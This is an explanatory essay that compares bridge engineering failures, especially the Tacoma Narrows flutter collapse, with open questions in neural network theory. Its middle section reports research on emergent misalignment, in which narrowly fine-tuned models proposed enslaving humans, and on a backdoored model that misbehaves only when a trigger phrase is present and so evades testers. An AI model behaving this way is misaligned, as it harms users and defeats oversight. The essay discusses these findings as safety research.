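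The margin a model needs also depends on who holds its weights. A developer that discovers it has underestimated a model on its own servers can restrict access or add safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to stop supplying new customers in that case. Once someone has stolen or published the weights, nobody can recall every copy, so the original margin has to cover every technique people invent for as long as the copies exist.

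## What happens when a failure lies outside the accepted theory?

A safety margin protects a structure only against the kinds of failure its designers considered. The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, could withstand a much stronger steady wind than the one that destroyed it. It broke up in a moderate gale on 7 November 1940, four months after it opened. Its designer had applied the accepted theory correctly, but the theory treated wind as a sideways push and left out the twisting that brought the bridge down.

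### The morning of 7 November

The central span was 853 metres long, the third longest in the world, but only 12 metres wide. A solid steel girder 2.4 metres deep ran along each side to stiffen the roadway. The span was 350 times as long as its girders were deep and 72 times as long as it was wide. The corresponding figures for the Golden Gate Bridge are 168 and 47, according to *1940 Narrows Bridge*, a history by the state's transportation department (WSDOT).

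According to most published accounts, the designers planned the bridge for steady winds of 100 or 120 mph. Wind pressure rises with the square of wind speed, so the 42 mph wind measured that morning exerted only 12 to 18% of the pressure they allowed for.

People already knew that the bridge moved. WSDOT's *"Galloping Gertie" collapses November 7, 1940* recounts that workers noticed waves in the deck in May, and some chewed lemons against seasickness. Engineers fitted hydraulic buffers and later tie-down cables, but the central span kept bouncing. F. Bert Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, tested scale models in a wind tunnel and saw that they sometimes twisted. He later said he had known that this twisting would destroy the real bridge. He finished his tests on 2 November and recommended either cutting holes in the girders or covering them with curved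 steel. State officials were drafting the contract when the bridge fell, and expected the first substantial protection to be in place within ten days.

That morning the deck was rising and falling in waves two to five feet high, as it often had before. At 10:03 it began to twist. Within four minutes the road was tilting from side to side by up to 45 degrees, about once every five seconds. A 600-foot section fell at 11:02, and the rest of the central span had fallen by 11:10. Everyone on the bridge escaped, but a dog left in a car died.

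### What deflection theory left out

The cables of a suspension bridge hang in a curve between the towers and hold up the deck. A heavy vehicle pulls the curve out of shape, so engineers add girders or trusses to spread the load along the deck. Older theory calculated the bending in these girders as if the cables kept their original shape. Deflection theory, which Leon Moisseiff introduced to American suspension bridges with the Manhattan Bridge of 1909, takes the change of shape into account:

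M = M₀ − h y − (H + h) v

Here M is the bending moment in the girders at a given point along the deck, and M₀ is the moment the traffic would cause in an ordinary beam of the same span. The bridge's own weight produces a cable tension H, and the traffic adds h. At that point, the cable hangs a distance y below a straight line between the tower tops, and the traffic makes the deck sink by v.

The last term is new. A tightly stretched cable resists being pulled out of shape, and the tension H is greater in longer and heavier bridges, so long bridges could have slender girders. In *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2022) simulated the disaster on a supercomputer using the bridge's real dimensions and stiffness. In their figures, the cables resisted a vertical wave as long as the span nearly 70 times as strongly as the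 girders did.

Slender girders were also cheap. Clark Eldridge, the state's engineer, had designed the bridge with trusses 25 feet deep. The federal agency paying part of the cost insisted on an outside consultant. Moisseiff told the agency that his changes, which included replacing the trusses with 8-foot girders, would cut the cost from $11 million to $7 million. WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine* reports that leading bridge engineers who have studied Eldridge's design think it would still be standing.

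Deflection theory was correct about cables and traffic, and engineers still use it. But to check a bridge against static wind, an engineer applies a fixed force and calculates how far the deck moves. If the drag coefficient was about 2, the steady wind force on each metre of deck that morning was only about 1.5% of that metre's weight. A larger force would give a larger sideways movement, but never a growing oscillation, because the calculation assumes that the force stays the same however the deck moves. It also doesn't test how well the deck resists twisting. In Song and colleagues' model, the deck's own resistance to twisting was about one eight-thousandth of what the cables provided.

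Earlier engineers had known that wind could destroy suspension bridges. Storms destroyed or badly damaged ten of them between 1818 and 1889, and John Roebling designed the Brooklyn Bridge to be stable against wind. But by the 1930s, leading designers blamed the old failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. Four months after the collapse, the Columbia professor J. K. Finch reviewed more than a century of failures and wrote that such movements were not new but "had simply been forgotten".

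### How flutter grows

Engineers call the fatal motion flutter. It needs no gusts, because the deck's own movement changes the air forces on it. In Song and colleagues' simulation, one swing went roughly as follows:

1. The edge facing the wind rises slightly. The air separates from it and forms a large vortex above that side of the deck.
2. Pressure is low inside the vortex, so the rising edge is pulled up further.
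3. By the end of the swing, the vortex has drifted to the middle of the deck, where it has almost no turning effect.
4. As the deck swings back, the vortex passes over the far side and pulls that side up, which is the way it is already moving.

The next vortex forms underneath and the process repeats in the other direction, so the air adds energy throughout the swing. In a slower wind, a vortex takes longer to cross the deck and pulls at the wrong times, which slows the twisting.

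MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, a set of notes for a mathematics course, describes the twisting with one equation for the angle θ of a section of deck:

θ″ + (b − a₁) θ′ + ωₙ² θ = 0

θ′ is the speed of rotation and θ″ its rate of change. The natural frequency of the twisting determines ωₙ. The number b measures damping, the rate at which friction in the bridge removes energy, and a₁ measures how strongly the air pushes in the direction of rotation. At low wind speeds a₁ is negative, so the wind steadies the deck. It rises as the wind strengthens, and once it exceeds b the total damping is negative. The size of each swing then changes in proportion to e^(kt), where k = (a₁ − b)/2.

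Suppose b is 0.02 per second. If a₁ is 0.01, the swings shrink by half in a little over two minutes. If a₁ is 0.06, they double every 35 seconds, and a tilt of one degree becomes 45 degrees in just over three minutes. These numbers are illustrative, and the equation stops being accurate long before 45 degrees. The equation does not include the strength of the steel, so a bridge made of stronger steel with the same stiffness and damping would have begun to flutter at the same wind speed.

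In Song and colleagues' simulation, twisting grew at a wind speed of 9 metres per second but not at 8. This agrees with several wind-tunnel experiments, which put the critical speed at about four times the product of the deck's width and its twisting frequency. But 9 metres per second is only 20 mph, and the bridge had stood through winds of over 50 mph that autumn without twisting. The simulation left out structural damping, which may account for part of the difference. The federal inquiry of 1941 pointed to a clamp that joined the north cable to the deck at mid-span and slipped just as the twisting began. While it held, the clamp probably prevented the slowest twisting motion, and faster twisting needs a stronger wind.

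### Was it resonance?

Many physics textbooks present the collapse as an example of resonance, in which an outside force happens to repeat at a structure's natural frequency. Wind blowing past a motionless deck sheds vortices at a regular rate. Green and Unruh note in *Tacoma Bridge Failure* that this rate is about once a second at 42 mph, but the bridge twisted about once every five seconds.

In *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure, and Undergraduate Physics Textbooks* (1991), K. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan set out to correct textbooks that attributed the bridge's collapse to resonance. They argued that the bridge failed through self-excitation, in which the motion itself produces the force that sustains it. Resonant motion is largest near one particular wind speed, while flutter, a form of self-excited motion, can grow at any speed above a threshold. Physics Today's *The Tacoma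 Narrows Bridge collapse* cites a 2003 article in which Bernard Feldman found no resonance peak for the bridge's twisting.

Resonance probably does explain the vertical waves. In the simulation, the vortices formed at the natural frequency of a wave that divided the span into ten parts. The deck's vertical motion locked on to them, grew for a while and then levelled off. People on the bridge had watched this self-limiting motion for four months, but they could learn little from it about a motion that would keep growing.

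Billah and Scanlan had not shown exactly how vortices produce negative damping. Allan Larsen showed this in 2000 by following vortices across the deck and calculating the work they did on it. The sequence of steps above agrees with his account.

A rival explanation of the final stage does not depend on the wind. In *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015), Gianni Arioli and Filippo Gazzola modelled only the structure and found that a large enough vertical oscillation can suddenly transfer its energy into twisting. This would explain why the motion changed so abruptly when the wind had barely changed. Gazzola had earlier argued, in *Nonlinearity in oscillating bridges* (2013), that none of the existing explanations was plausible.

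Song and colleagues tested this in a simulation. When they removed the wind just before twisting became the dominant motion, the twisting stopped growing. The deck still twisted when they kept the wind but prevented all vertical motion. Arioli and Gazzola's energy threshold for the ten-part wave is 82 megajoules. If the waves on the real bridge measured five feet from crest to trough along the whole span, they held only about 17 megajoules. Wind therefore seems to have been essential to the twisting, though the simulation does not explain why it began at 10:03 that morning rather than in an earlier storm.

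### Measuring what nobody could calculate

Aircraft engineers already had a mathematical theory of flutter, published by Theodore Theodorsen in 1935, that gave the air forces on a thin oscillating wing. If bridge designers had known of it, they might have thought to check for flutter. But the theory could not have given them the right wind speed for a bridge, because air flows smoothly around a thin wing and breaks away from a blunt bridge deck. *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity* (Scanlan, 2002) describes a 1948 attempt to apply Theodorsen's theory to Tacoma as a clear misapplication.

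Scanlan and his student John Tomko took a more practical approach in 1971. They mounted a short model section of deck on springs in a wind tunnel, set it moving and recorded how fast the motion died away or grew. From such records they calculated coefficients called flutter derivatives. One of them, A₂*, gives the air's contribution to damping in the equation above:

a₁ = ρ B⁴ ω A₂* / 2I

Here ρ is the density of air, B the width of the deck, ω the twisting frequency in radians per second, and I the deck's rotational inertia per metre of length. Engineers don't have to calculate the turbulence, because the measured coefficient already includes its effect. They then combine the coefficients with the natural motions of the whole bridge to find its critical wind speed.

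This phenomenological law treats the air forces as proportional to the motion, which is reasonable only for small movements. Scale is a harder problem, because the Reynolds number, which compares the inertia of a flow with its viscosity, can be several orders of magnitude too low for a small model in a wind tunnel. Engineers usually argue that this matters little because air separates at a deck's sharp edges at any scale, but Scanlan called that assumption mostly unverified. Song and colleagues relied on it too, since their simulated Reynolds number was about 300 times too low. Two research groups predicted the response of Japan's Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge to well within 10%, but only for a 1:100 model.

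The record since 1940 is nevertheless good. According to Scanlan, no comparable catastrophe had occurred by 2002, although many bridges still moved in the wind and the Golden Gate's stability was only marginally acceptable. The United States requires wind-tunnel tests for bridges built with federal money. The replacement bridge at Tacoma opened in 1950 with a deeper truss, hydraulic dampers, and slots in the deck to let air through. ASCE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridges* reports no wind damage to it. Engineers achieved this without agreeing on the exact cause of the collapse, because they could measure whether a proposed deck would gain or lose energy in the wind.

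### An effect too small to matter

In *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977), Sibly and Walker saw a pattern in five bridge failures that occurred about thirty years apart, the fourth of which was Tacoma Narrows. They argued that the designers had generally provided the strength the accepted method required, but that a different neglected effect became critical each time.

| Bridge | Effect that became critical |
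|---|---|
| Dee, 1847 | Sideways instability of long cast-iron girders |
| Tay, 1879 | Wind pressure on a tall, narrow structure |
| Quebec, 1907 | Buckling of very large compression members |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | Flutter of a light, narrow deck |
| Milford Haven, 1970 | Buckling of thin steel plates during construction |

Some cases fit the pattern less well because ordinary errors contributed alongside new effects. The Tay Bridge also had badly made ironwork, and the designers of the Quebec Bridge had underestimated its weight after lengthening the span. The pattern is still a reason for suspicion when designers take a successful type well beyond the sizes at which it succeeded, but they can't tell from it which effect to look for. London's Millennium Bridge swayed under its pedestrians in 2000, yet another problem that standard design checks did not cover.

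### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Developers often adapt a finished language model by fine-tuning it, that is, training it further on a small set of examples. They mainly check that the model has learned the new task and kept its old abilities. Such a check would miss the failure described in *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues. They reported that training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations.

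Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exercises. In each, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant's answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The examples said nothing about ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions many times each, including what it would do as ruler of the world and how to relieve boredom, and used another model to score the answers. Some answers contained proposals to enslave humans, praise for Nazi leaders or dangerous advice.

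| Fine-tuning examples | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|
| None (the original GPT-4o) | 0% |
| Secure code | Almost none |
| Insecure code that the user requested for a security class | Almost none |
| Insecure code without explanation | About 20% |

The third row is the most informative because its code was the same as the fourth row's. The flaws themselves therefore cannot have caused the change, which depended on the apparent intention behind them. The 20% figure applies to questions chosen because they produced striking answers. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6%.

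The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and even a model with half a billion weights showed the effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model from Meta, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

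### The search for an order parameter

Physicists describe many abrupt changes with an order parameter, a single measure that is zero on one side of a transition and nonzero on the other. A magnet's overall magnetization, for example, falls to zero when the magnet gets hot enough. The total damping b − a₁ is similarly useful for flutter, since its sign shows whether small swings will die out or grow. A measure like this for emergent misalignment would let developers anticipate it.

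Turner and colleagues trained a very small add-on to a model and found that the direction of its learned weights turned sharply during a short stretch of training, around the time the model became capable of broad misalignment. The size of the gradient also peaked then. But Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch, in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (2025), tracked what models wrote during training and found that the main change in behaviour came after the gradient peaked. A developer watching the gradient would get a warning, but not a measurement of how the model behaves.

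In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI instead examined the model's internal activity and identified a pattern associated with morally dubious characters in the training text. Strengthening this pattern made a model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment. It is probably the closest thing so far to an order parameter, but it is not a purely macroscopic measure because they found it using mechanistic interpretability.

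Other evidence suggests that one number may not be enough. In the steering experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, researchers added a pattern associated with honesty to the misaligned model's internal activity. Fine-tuning had lowered the model's score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it to between 74.6% and 79.4%. The rate of misaligned answers fell only to between 20.8% and 24.2%, roughly half of what it had been. Honesty and broader misalignment are therefore related but separate quantities.

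Misalignment also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity in response to a question before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds for other models and data, developers could use it to choose which questions to test, though they would still have to run the tests.

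### How far the comparison with Tacoma goes

In both cases, people checked the wrong kind of response. A static wind calculation could not reveal flutter, and a test of coding skill would not reveal what a model says to someone who is bored. A broader test can find such problems even if no one can fully explain them. Developers can put varied questions to every fine-tuned model before release, just as engineers test scale models of bridge decks in wind tunnels.

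The mechanisms are quite different, however. Flutter is a feedback loop between a deck and the air, whereas emergent misalignment seems to occur when a model generalises more broadly than its examples required. No one has an equation that predicts from the training data when this will happen. Engineers can also convert results from a small deck to a large one, with the reservations Scanlan described, but AI researchers have no equivalent method for models. Betley and colleagues found much lower rates of misalignment in a smaller open model than in GPT-4o, and rates as high as 50% in a later model.

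Emergent misalignment is easier to repair than the damage to the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, whose central span was a total loss. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model by fine-tuning it on a few hundred good examples.

Such a failure can also be much harder to detect. Betley and colleagues trained one version of GPT-4o to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent, so testers who did not know the phrase would probably have passed the model as safe.

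## Do neural networks separate into scales as steel and gases do?

The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge misjudged the wind, but they were right to treat steel as a uniform material. Structural steel is made of crystal grains a few hundredths of a millimetre across, each stiffer in some directions than in others. The bridge's girders were roughly 100,000 times as deep as a grain is wide. Any part of a girder that mattered in the calculations contained millions of grains pointing in all directions, so their differences cancelled out. Physicists use the term "scale separation" for such a wide gap between the size of the parts and the size of the behaviour. Macroscopic laws for neural networks will be much easier to find if networks have a similar gap.

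### When an average can stand for a material

Engineers who treat a material as uniform need to know how large a sample must be to represent it. Such a sample is called a representative volume element. If steel grains are 0.02 mm across, a cube with 1 mm sides holds about 125,000 of them and has nearly the same stiffness as any other such cube. Concrete contains pebbles up to 20 mm across, so laboratories commonly test cubes with 150 mm sides. Engineers can find the right size by testing larger and larger samples until the result stops changing.

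Homogenization is the mathematical method of replacing a finely structured material with a uniform one that behaves in the same way on a large scale. Suppose a wall consists of equally thick layers, alternating between a material with heat conductivity 1 and another with conductivity 100. Heat that crosses the wall has to pass through every layer, so the resistances add up. Resistance is proportional to one divided by conductivity, which gives

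conductivity across the layers = 1 / [(1/1 + 1/100)/2] ≈ 2

Heat that flows along the layers can use both materials side by side, so the conductivities themselves average:

conductivity along the layers = (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5

The wall is half good conductor in both cases, but it conducts 25 times as well in one direction as in the other. Arranging the two materials in a flat checkerboard instead would give a conductivity of 10. Arrangement therefore matters as well as proportions, and it matters even more in a neural network. Shuffling the weights within each layer of a trained network would preserve their average and spread but destroy what the network had learned.

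Averaging also works for some properties of a material and fails for others. If one link in a chain of 1,000 identical links is replaced with a link of half the cross-sectional area, the chain stretches only 0.1% more under a given pull but breaks at half the load. Similarly, a short crack in a metal plate hardly changes the plate's stiffness, but it concentrates stress at its tip, so the plate's strength depends on its worst crack rather than its average one.

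Damage can also make it impossible to find a representative sample. When concrete begins to fail, further deformation concentrates in a narrow band while the rest of the sample relaxes. The average strain then depends on how much undamaged concrete the sample includes, so using a larger sample changes the average without making it more accurate.

Turbulence is also difficult because it has no natural gap between scales at which engineers can stop following the details and start averaging. Large eddies break up into smaller ones, down to the size at which viscosity stops them. At a Reynolds number of one million, the largest eddies are about 30,000 times as wide as the smallest, and there are eddies of every size in between.

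### Why physics is simple

Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, attributes the success of physics to how few numbers its laws require. Suppose a physicist wants to describe 100 interacting particles. The number of interaction strengths she must measure depends on what she can assume:

- If any group of particles may interact in its own way, there are about 10³⁰ strengths.
- If only pairs interact, there are 4,950.
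- If the particles form a line and only neighbours interact, there are about 100.
- If the interaction is also the same everywhere, there is one.

If a theory has only one number to measure, a physicist can do a few experiments and predict the results of all the others. If it has 10³⁰ numbers, she would have to perform nearly every possible experiment, and her theory would be no better than a table of results. Roberts considers a limit on group size far too weak by itself, because theories with only that restriction look nothing like the ones that describe the universe.

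Most neural networks do not obviously satisfy the stronger assumptions. In an ordinary layer, every neuron receives signals from every neuron in the layer before, so no neuron has particular neighbours. Every weight also has its own value. Networks that reuse the same weights across an image are a partial exception.

Roberts instead looks for simplicity in the correlations between a network's outputs for different inputs. A complete description for 100 inputs could require about 10³⁰ numbers. If the layers are infinitely wide, it requires on the order of 10⁴, and the most important correction for finite width raises this to about 10⁸. These counts are far smaller, but they still grow with the amount of data, whereas the physicist needs only one number however many particles she adds. Roberts's argument therefore extends to networks only in part. It gives theorists a reason to look for simple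 descriptions, since a network that could learn anything equally well would do no better than guessing on new data, but it does not guarantee one as simple as a law of physics.

### Layers of infinite width

Theorists imagine networks with infinitely wide layers, as physicists imagine gases with infinitely many molecules, because the mathematics becomes simpler and the answer may still be nearly right for a real system. But networks have more than one infinite-width limit, and which one applies depends on how strongly the neurons contribute to the output.

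The output of a network with one layer of n neurons is the sum of the neurons' contributions, multiplied by a scaling factor. If the factor is 1/√n, the random contributions in an untrained network give an output of about 1. Training can then change the output by 1 if every neuron changes by only 1/√n in a helpful direction, because n changes of that size, each multiplied by 1/√n, add up to 1. With 10,000 neurons, each changes by about 1%, and with infinitely many, the change in each is negligible.

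Researchers call this the lazy regime. Training leaves the network's features, the input patterns that its neurons respond to, unchanged. The network learns only how to combine them, which is mathematically equivalent to linear regression. Theorists can solve this case almost completely, but it excludes networks that learn new features, as most useful ones must.

If the factor is 1/n instead, each neuron must change by about 1 to have the same effect, so the features change even at infinite width. In this feature-learning regime, theorists follow the distribution of all the neurons, much as physicists follow a gas's density without tracking each molecule. Simon and colleagues compare the two regimes to metal that springs back after a small load and metal that a larger load has permanently deformed.

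The difference also appears in small networks. Chizat and colleagues (2019) trained a network of 200 neurons to reproduce the output of a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons moved far and clustered around the directions of the three. When they multiplied it by 30, the error still fell but the neurons barely moved. Two networks can therefore fit the same examples while differing greatly inside. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, note that whether the change from one regime to the other is sharp depends on the model.

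### Depth as time

In many modern networks, including language models, each layer adds an adjustment to a running signal. If a network has L layers and the program multiplies each adjustment by 1/L, the signal changes smoothly from layer to layer, and depth behaves like continuous time. For example, if each layer increases the signal by a fraction 1/L, ten layers multiply it by 2.594 and a hundred layers by 2.705, which is within 0.5% of the continuous limit of 2.718.

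If the program multiplies each adjustment by 1/√L instead, the signal wanders randomly through the layers, like a particle in warm water. Simon and colleagues report that the two scalings lead to qualitatively different solutions in realistic language-model architectures, and that researchers do not yet know which matters more.

### How far real networks are from infinity

The gas laws are reliable because the relative fluctuation of an average over N independent molecules shrinks as 1/√N. By the same rule, an average over 10,000 independent neurons typically fluctuates by 1%. That is a billion times the fluctuation in 0.4 litres of air, and a layer would need 10²² neurons to match the gas. Most structural engineers could tolerate a 1% error, since their steel varies by more than that. But training makes neurons correlated, and if every pair had a correlation of just 0.01, the fluctuation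 would stay near 10% however many neurons were added.

Width can also be misleading by itself. Roberts and his collaborators calculated that in simple multilayer networks, the corrections to the infinite-width theory grow in proportion to depth divided by width. This ratio is 1% for a network with 100 layers of 10,000 neurons, and 50% for one with 100 layers of 200 neurons, which is too high for small corrections to be enough. The same ratio determines how much networks vary between random starts. Roberts concludes that successful networks should have a small but nonzero ratio, because a network can learn features only through the corrections to the lazy limit he started from.

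When theorists take the limit of an infinitely large network, they often need to increase the amount of data too, at a fixed ratio to the network's size. Physicists taking the infinite limit of a gas similarly increase its volume along with the number of molecules, because infinitely many molecules in a fixed box would not describe any real gas. Simon and colleagues point out that an infinitely large network can fit a fixed set of examples perfectly, so the limit with fixed data cannot explain how performance improves with size.

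The best practical evidence for these limits comes from choosing hyperparameters, the settings for training. Under the usual conventions, the best learning rate, for example, falls as a network gets wider, so developers cannot copy it from a narrow model to a wide one. Greg Yang and colleagues derived scaling rules, called the maximal update parameterization, that keep feature learning stable as width increases. They trained language models of several widths under these rules and found that the best learning rate stayed nearly constant. Developers can therefore tune a narrow model cheaply and use the same settings for a wide one.

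Transferring the best training settings from a narrow network to a wider one resembles the way engineers use wind-tunnel results from a small bridge deck, and it works better than the theory can yet explain. The proof applies to infinitely wide networks, while the width of a real network is much smaller than the size of its dataset. The method is useful only if the best settings stabilise quickly as width grows, and researchers have begun to explain why they do. Even then, only the settings transfer, so the method doesn't establish that the wider network will behave like the narrow one.

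### The Discretization Hypothesis

Much of this work rests on a belief that Simon and colleagues named the Discretization Hypothesis in April 2026. It holds that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to an infinitely large model. They compare a network to the grid a computer uses to solve an equation for something continuous, such as the weather. A finer grid gives a smaller error but takes more computation. On this view, increasing a network's width and depth is like making the grid finer, and a larger model performs better because it is closer to the infinite one.

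Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it. They say it would be false if finite size gave networks a general benefit that nothing else could provide. Roberts's result does not refute the hypothesis. Finite width lets his networks learn features, but infinitely wide networks can also do so if the output has the 1/n scaling.

A more serious limitation for safety is that the test concerns average performance. A coarse grid can accurately predict the average temperature of a metal plate and still miss a hot spot between its points. Similarly, the Discretization Hypothesis could hold for a network's average performance even if the network behaved very differently from its infinite counterpart on a few unusual requests.

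### Spectra without a clear gap

Researchers can look for scale separation by measuring the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. The eigenvalues of a matrix called the Hessian give this curvature along independent directions. If a network separated cleanly into scales, a few eigenvalues would be large and the rest would be close to zero, with a wide gap between the two groups.

Trained networks partly fit this description. Huang and Deng report that a few large eigenvalues stand out from the many near zero, and that training tends to move along the directions of those few. But the small eigenvalues spread further towards the large ones than standard random matrix theory predicts. This mismatch makes it harder to decide which directions are safe to ignore, though it is not surprising, because the theory strictly applies only to independent random data. Other researchers have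 found similarly long tails in the weights themselves.

The training data may be one cause. In ordinary text, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law). The words ranked 11 to 100, 101 to 1,000, and 1,001 to 10,000 therefore each make up about the same share of the text. Word frequencies, like the sizes of eddies in a turbulent fluid, have no natural cutoff. Images and sounds also have structure at many scales.

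Macroscopic laws can exist without a gap between scales. Physicists developed the renormalization group for systems with important behaviour at every scale, such as a magnet on the verge of losing its magnetism. They average over the finest details, work out how the remaining interactions have changed, and repeat. Often most details stop mattering. Roberts applies a version of this method to networks by treating each layer as a coarser description of the one before it. So far, the method has explained how signals pass through a network much better than it has explained what the network will output.

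### One weight in seven billion

Removing one molecule from a gas does not noticeably change its pressure. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing one weight can ruin a language model. When they set a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion weights, it began to produce gibberish. Removing 7,000 of its other largest weights, some of them larger than that one, lowered its accuracy by no more than a few percentage points.

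| Version of Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| One super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |

Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss. A perplexity of 6 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely words.

The super weight is in an early layer, where it multiplies a large signal into an enormous one. Later layers pass this signal on almost unchanged, whatever the prompt, and it helps keep common words such as "the" from dominating the predictions. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model assigned 81.4% probability to "cold". Without the super weight, its most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. When Yu and colleagues restored the signal by hand, the model regained about 42% of its lost accuracy,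 so the signal explains only part of the effect. They found no more than six super weights in any model they examined.

Later work has confirmed the effect in some models, but its extent remains uncertain. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified in five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all five. In OLMo-7B it rose from 9.59 to 42,024, though accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. They then removed the largest weights from five other models and saw no measurable effect. They concluded that the effect is not universal, but the second test is weak evidence for this because a super weight is often not the largest weight in its model.

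Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each word to a few of many small subnetworks. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) reports removing likely super weights from several of these models. Only Qwen3 stopped producing coherent text. Wesel suggests that spreading the work among experts during training usually prevents any one weight from becoming indispensable, but did not test this explanation.

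Most weights do seem to be individually unimportant. Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers removed 30–50% of a model's weights without retraining it, and its performance did not collapse. Cui and Wang (2024), in *Cherry on Top*, likewise found that a small set of weights has a disproportionate influence in many kinds of language model, while the great majority have very little. A random fault in one weight of Llama-7B would have about a one in seven billion chance of hitting the super weight, so the average effect of such faults would be small, but that average offers no protection against someone who knows where the super weight is.

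Super weights are hard to reconcile with theories in which each neuron contributes a tiny share of the output, but they do not rule out every macroscopic description of networks. Engineers also rely on structures with a few critical bolts, which they list and inspect. Developers can do something similar, since Yu and colleagues' method can find super weights with a single short prompt. The method works because super weights produce a huge signal on every prompt, so it would miss a weight that mattered only for one rare and dangerous behaviour.

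A network's important weights are also not necessarily useful for controlling it. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B, in sets of 100 to 8,192. Accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%, no better than guessing among four answers. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer, accuracy rose to 64%.

### Which quantities average well?

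The loss on ordinary text is the clearest case of a quantity in neural networks that averages well. It changes smoothly enough as models grow that researchers can fit empirical laws to it. The course of training is also fairly predictable. Simon and colleagues report that when each step uses all the training examples, a smooth equation with a penalty for curvature closely matches the path realistic networks take. With the right scaling, the best learning rate approaches a stable value as networks get wider. These results concern how well a network learns overall, and they mostly treat the content of its training data as given.

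Perplexity, a measure of a network's average error in predicting text, can stay fairly low even after the network has lost most of its abilities. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, disabled 10 of the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Its average score on five difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming fell from 75.6% to 1.8%, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 3.33 to 5.18. Disabling ten experts at random changed neither figure by much. Someone who monitored only perplexity would have seen moderate damage.

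Nobody has shown that the quantities that matter most for safety average out as well as the loss does. These include how often a model refuses a dangerous request, whether a hidden trigger changes its behaviour, and how badly it can behave at its worst. Some of them depend on extremes, much as a chain's strength depends on its weakest link rather than its average one. Others may be large-scale properties. For example, the pattern that OpenAI's researchers linked to emergent misalignment affected a model's answers on many subjects at once.

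Researchers could test this the way engineers look for a representative sample of concrete. They could train models of increasing width on the same data, from several random starts, and measure how often each model refuses a fixed set of dangerous requests. If the refusal rate approached one value and varied less between random starts as width increased, the rate would be a plausible candidate for a macroscopic law. If it kept changing, testing a small model would reveal little about how often a larger one refuses, even if the loss had fallen smoothly.

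## Is anything conserved or monotone in a neural network, and does it limit behaviour?

The laws of thermodynamics forbid some changes because the energy of an isolated system stays constant and its entropy never falls. Averaging over many molecules makes these laws reliable, but it does not explain why they forbid anything. Theorists have proved that neural network training also has conserved quantities, which stay constant, and monotone ones, which change in only one direction. Most of these concern the weights, and it is much less clear that they restrict what a network does.

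### Two weights

The simplest example is a network with two weights, u and v, whose output is f(x) = uvx. Under gradient flow, the idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and the exact gradient, each weight moves at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss. The loss depends on the weights only through their product. If g is the rate at which the loss rises with that product, then

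du/dt = −vg and dv/dt = −ug

The rate of change of u² − v² is therefore

2u(−vg) − 2v(−ug) = 0

so u² − v² stays constant whatever the data are. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, use this network as their first example of a conservation law, which they define as a quantity that stays constant for every dataset and every starting point.

Suppose training starts at u = 2 and v = 1, so that u² − v² is 3 and the product uv is 2. If the correct answer is always six times the input, training ends at about u = 2.77 and v = 2.16, where the product is 6 and u² − v² is still 3. If the correct answer is minus six times the input, training ends at about u = 2.77 and v = −2.16. Every real number is the product of u and v somewhere on the curve u² − v² = 3, so the law determines only how the product is split between the two weights and doesn't rule out any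 behaviour the network is capable of.

The one exception is when u and v both start at exactly 1. They then stay equal, so their product cannot be negative, and a network trained towards −6 would stall at zero. But a random start almost never produces exactly equal weights.

### Symmetries and laws

In 1918 Emmy Noether proved that, roughly, every continuous symmetry of a physical system gives rise to a conserved quantity. Energy, for example, is conserved because the laws of physics are the same at all times. The two-weight network has a symmetry too, since doubling u and halving v leaves the output unchanged. In *Neural Mechanics* (2020), Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues derived conserved quantities from three symmetries common in larger networks.

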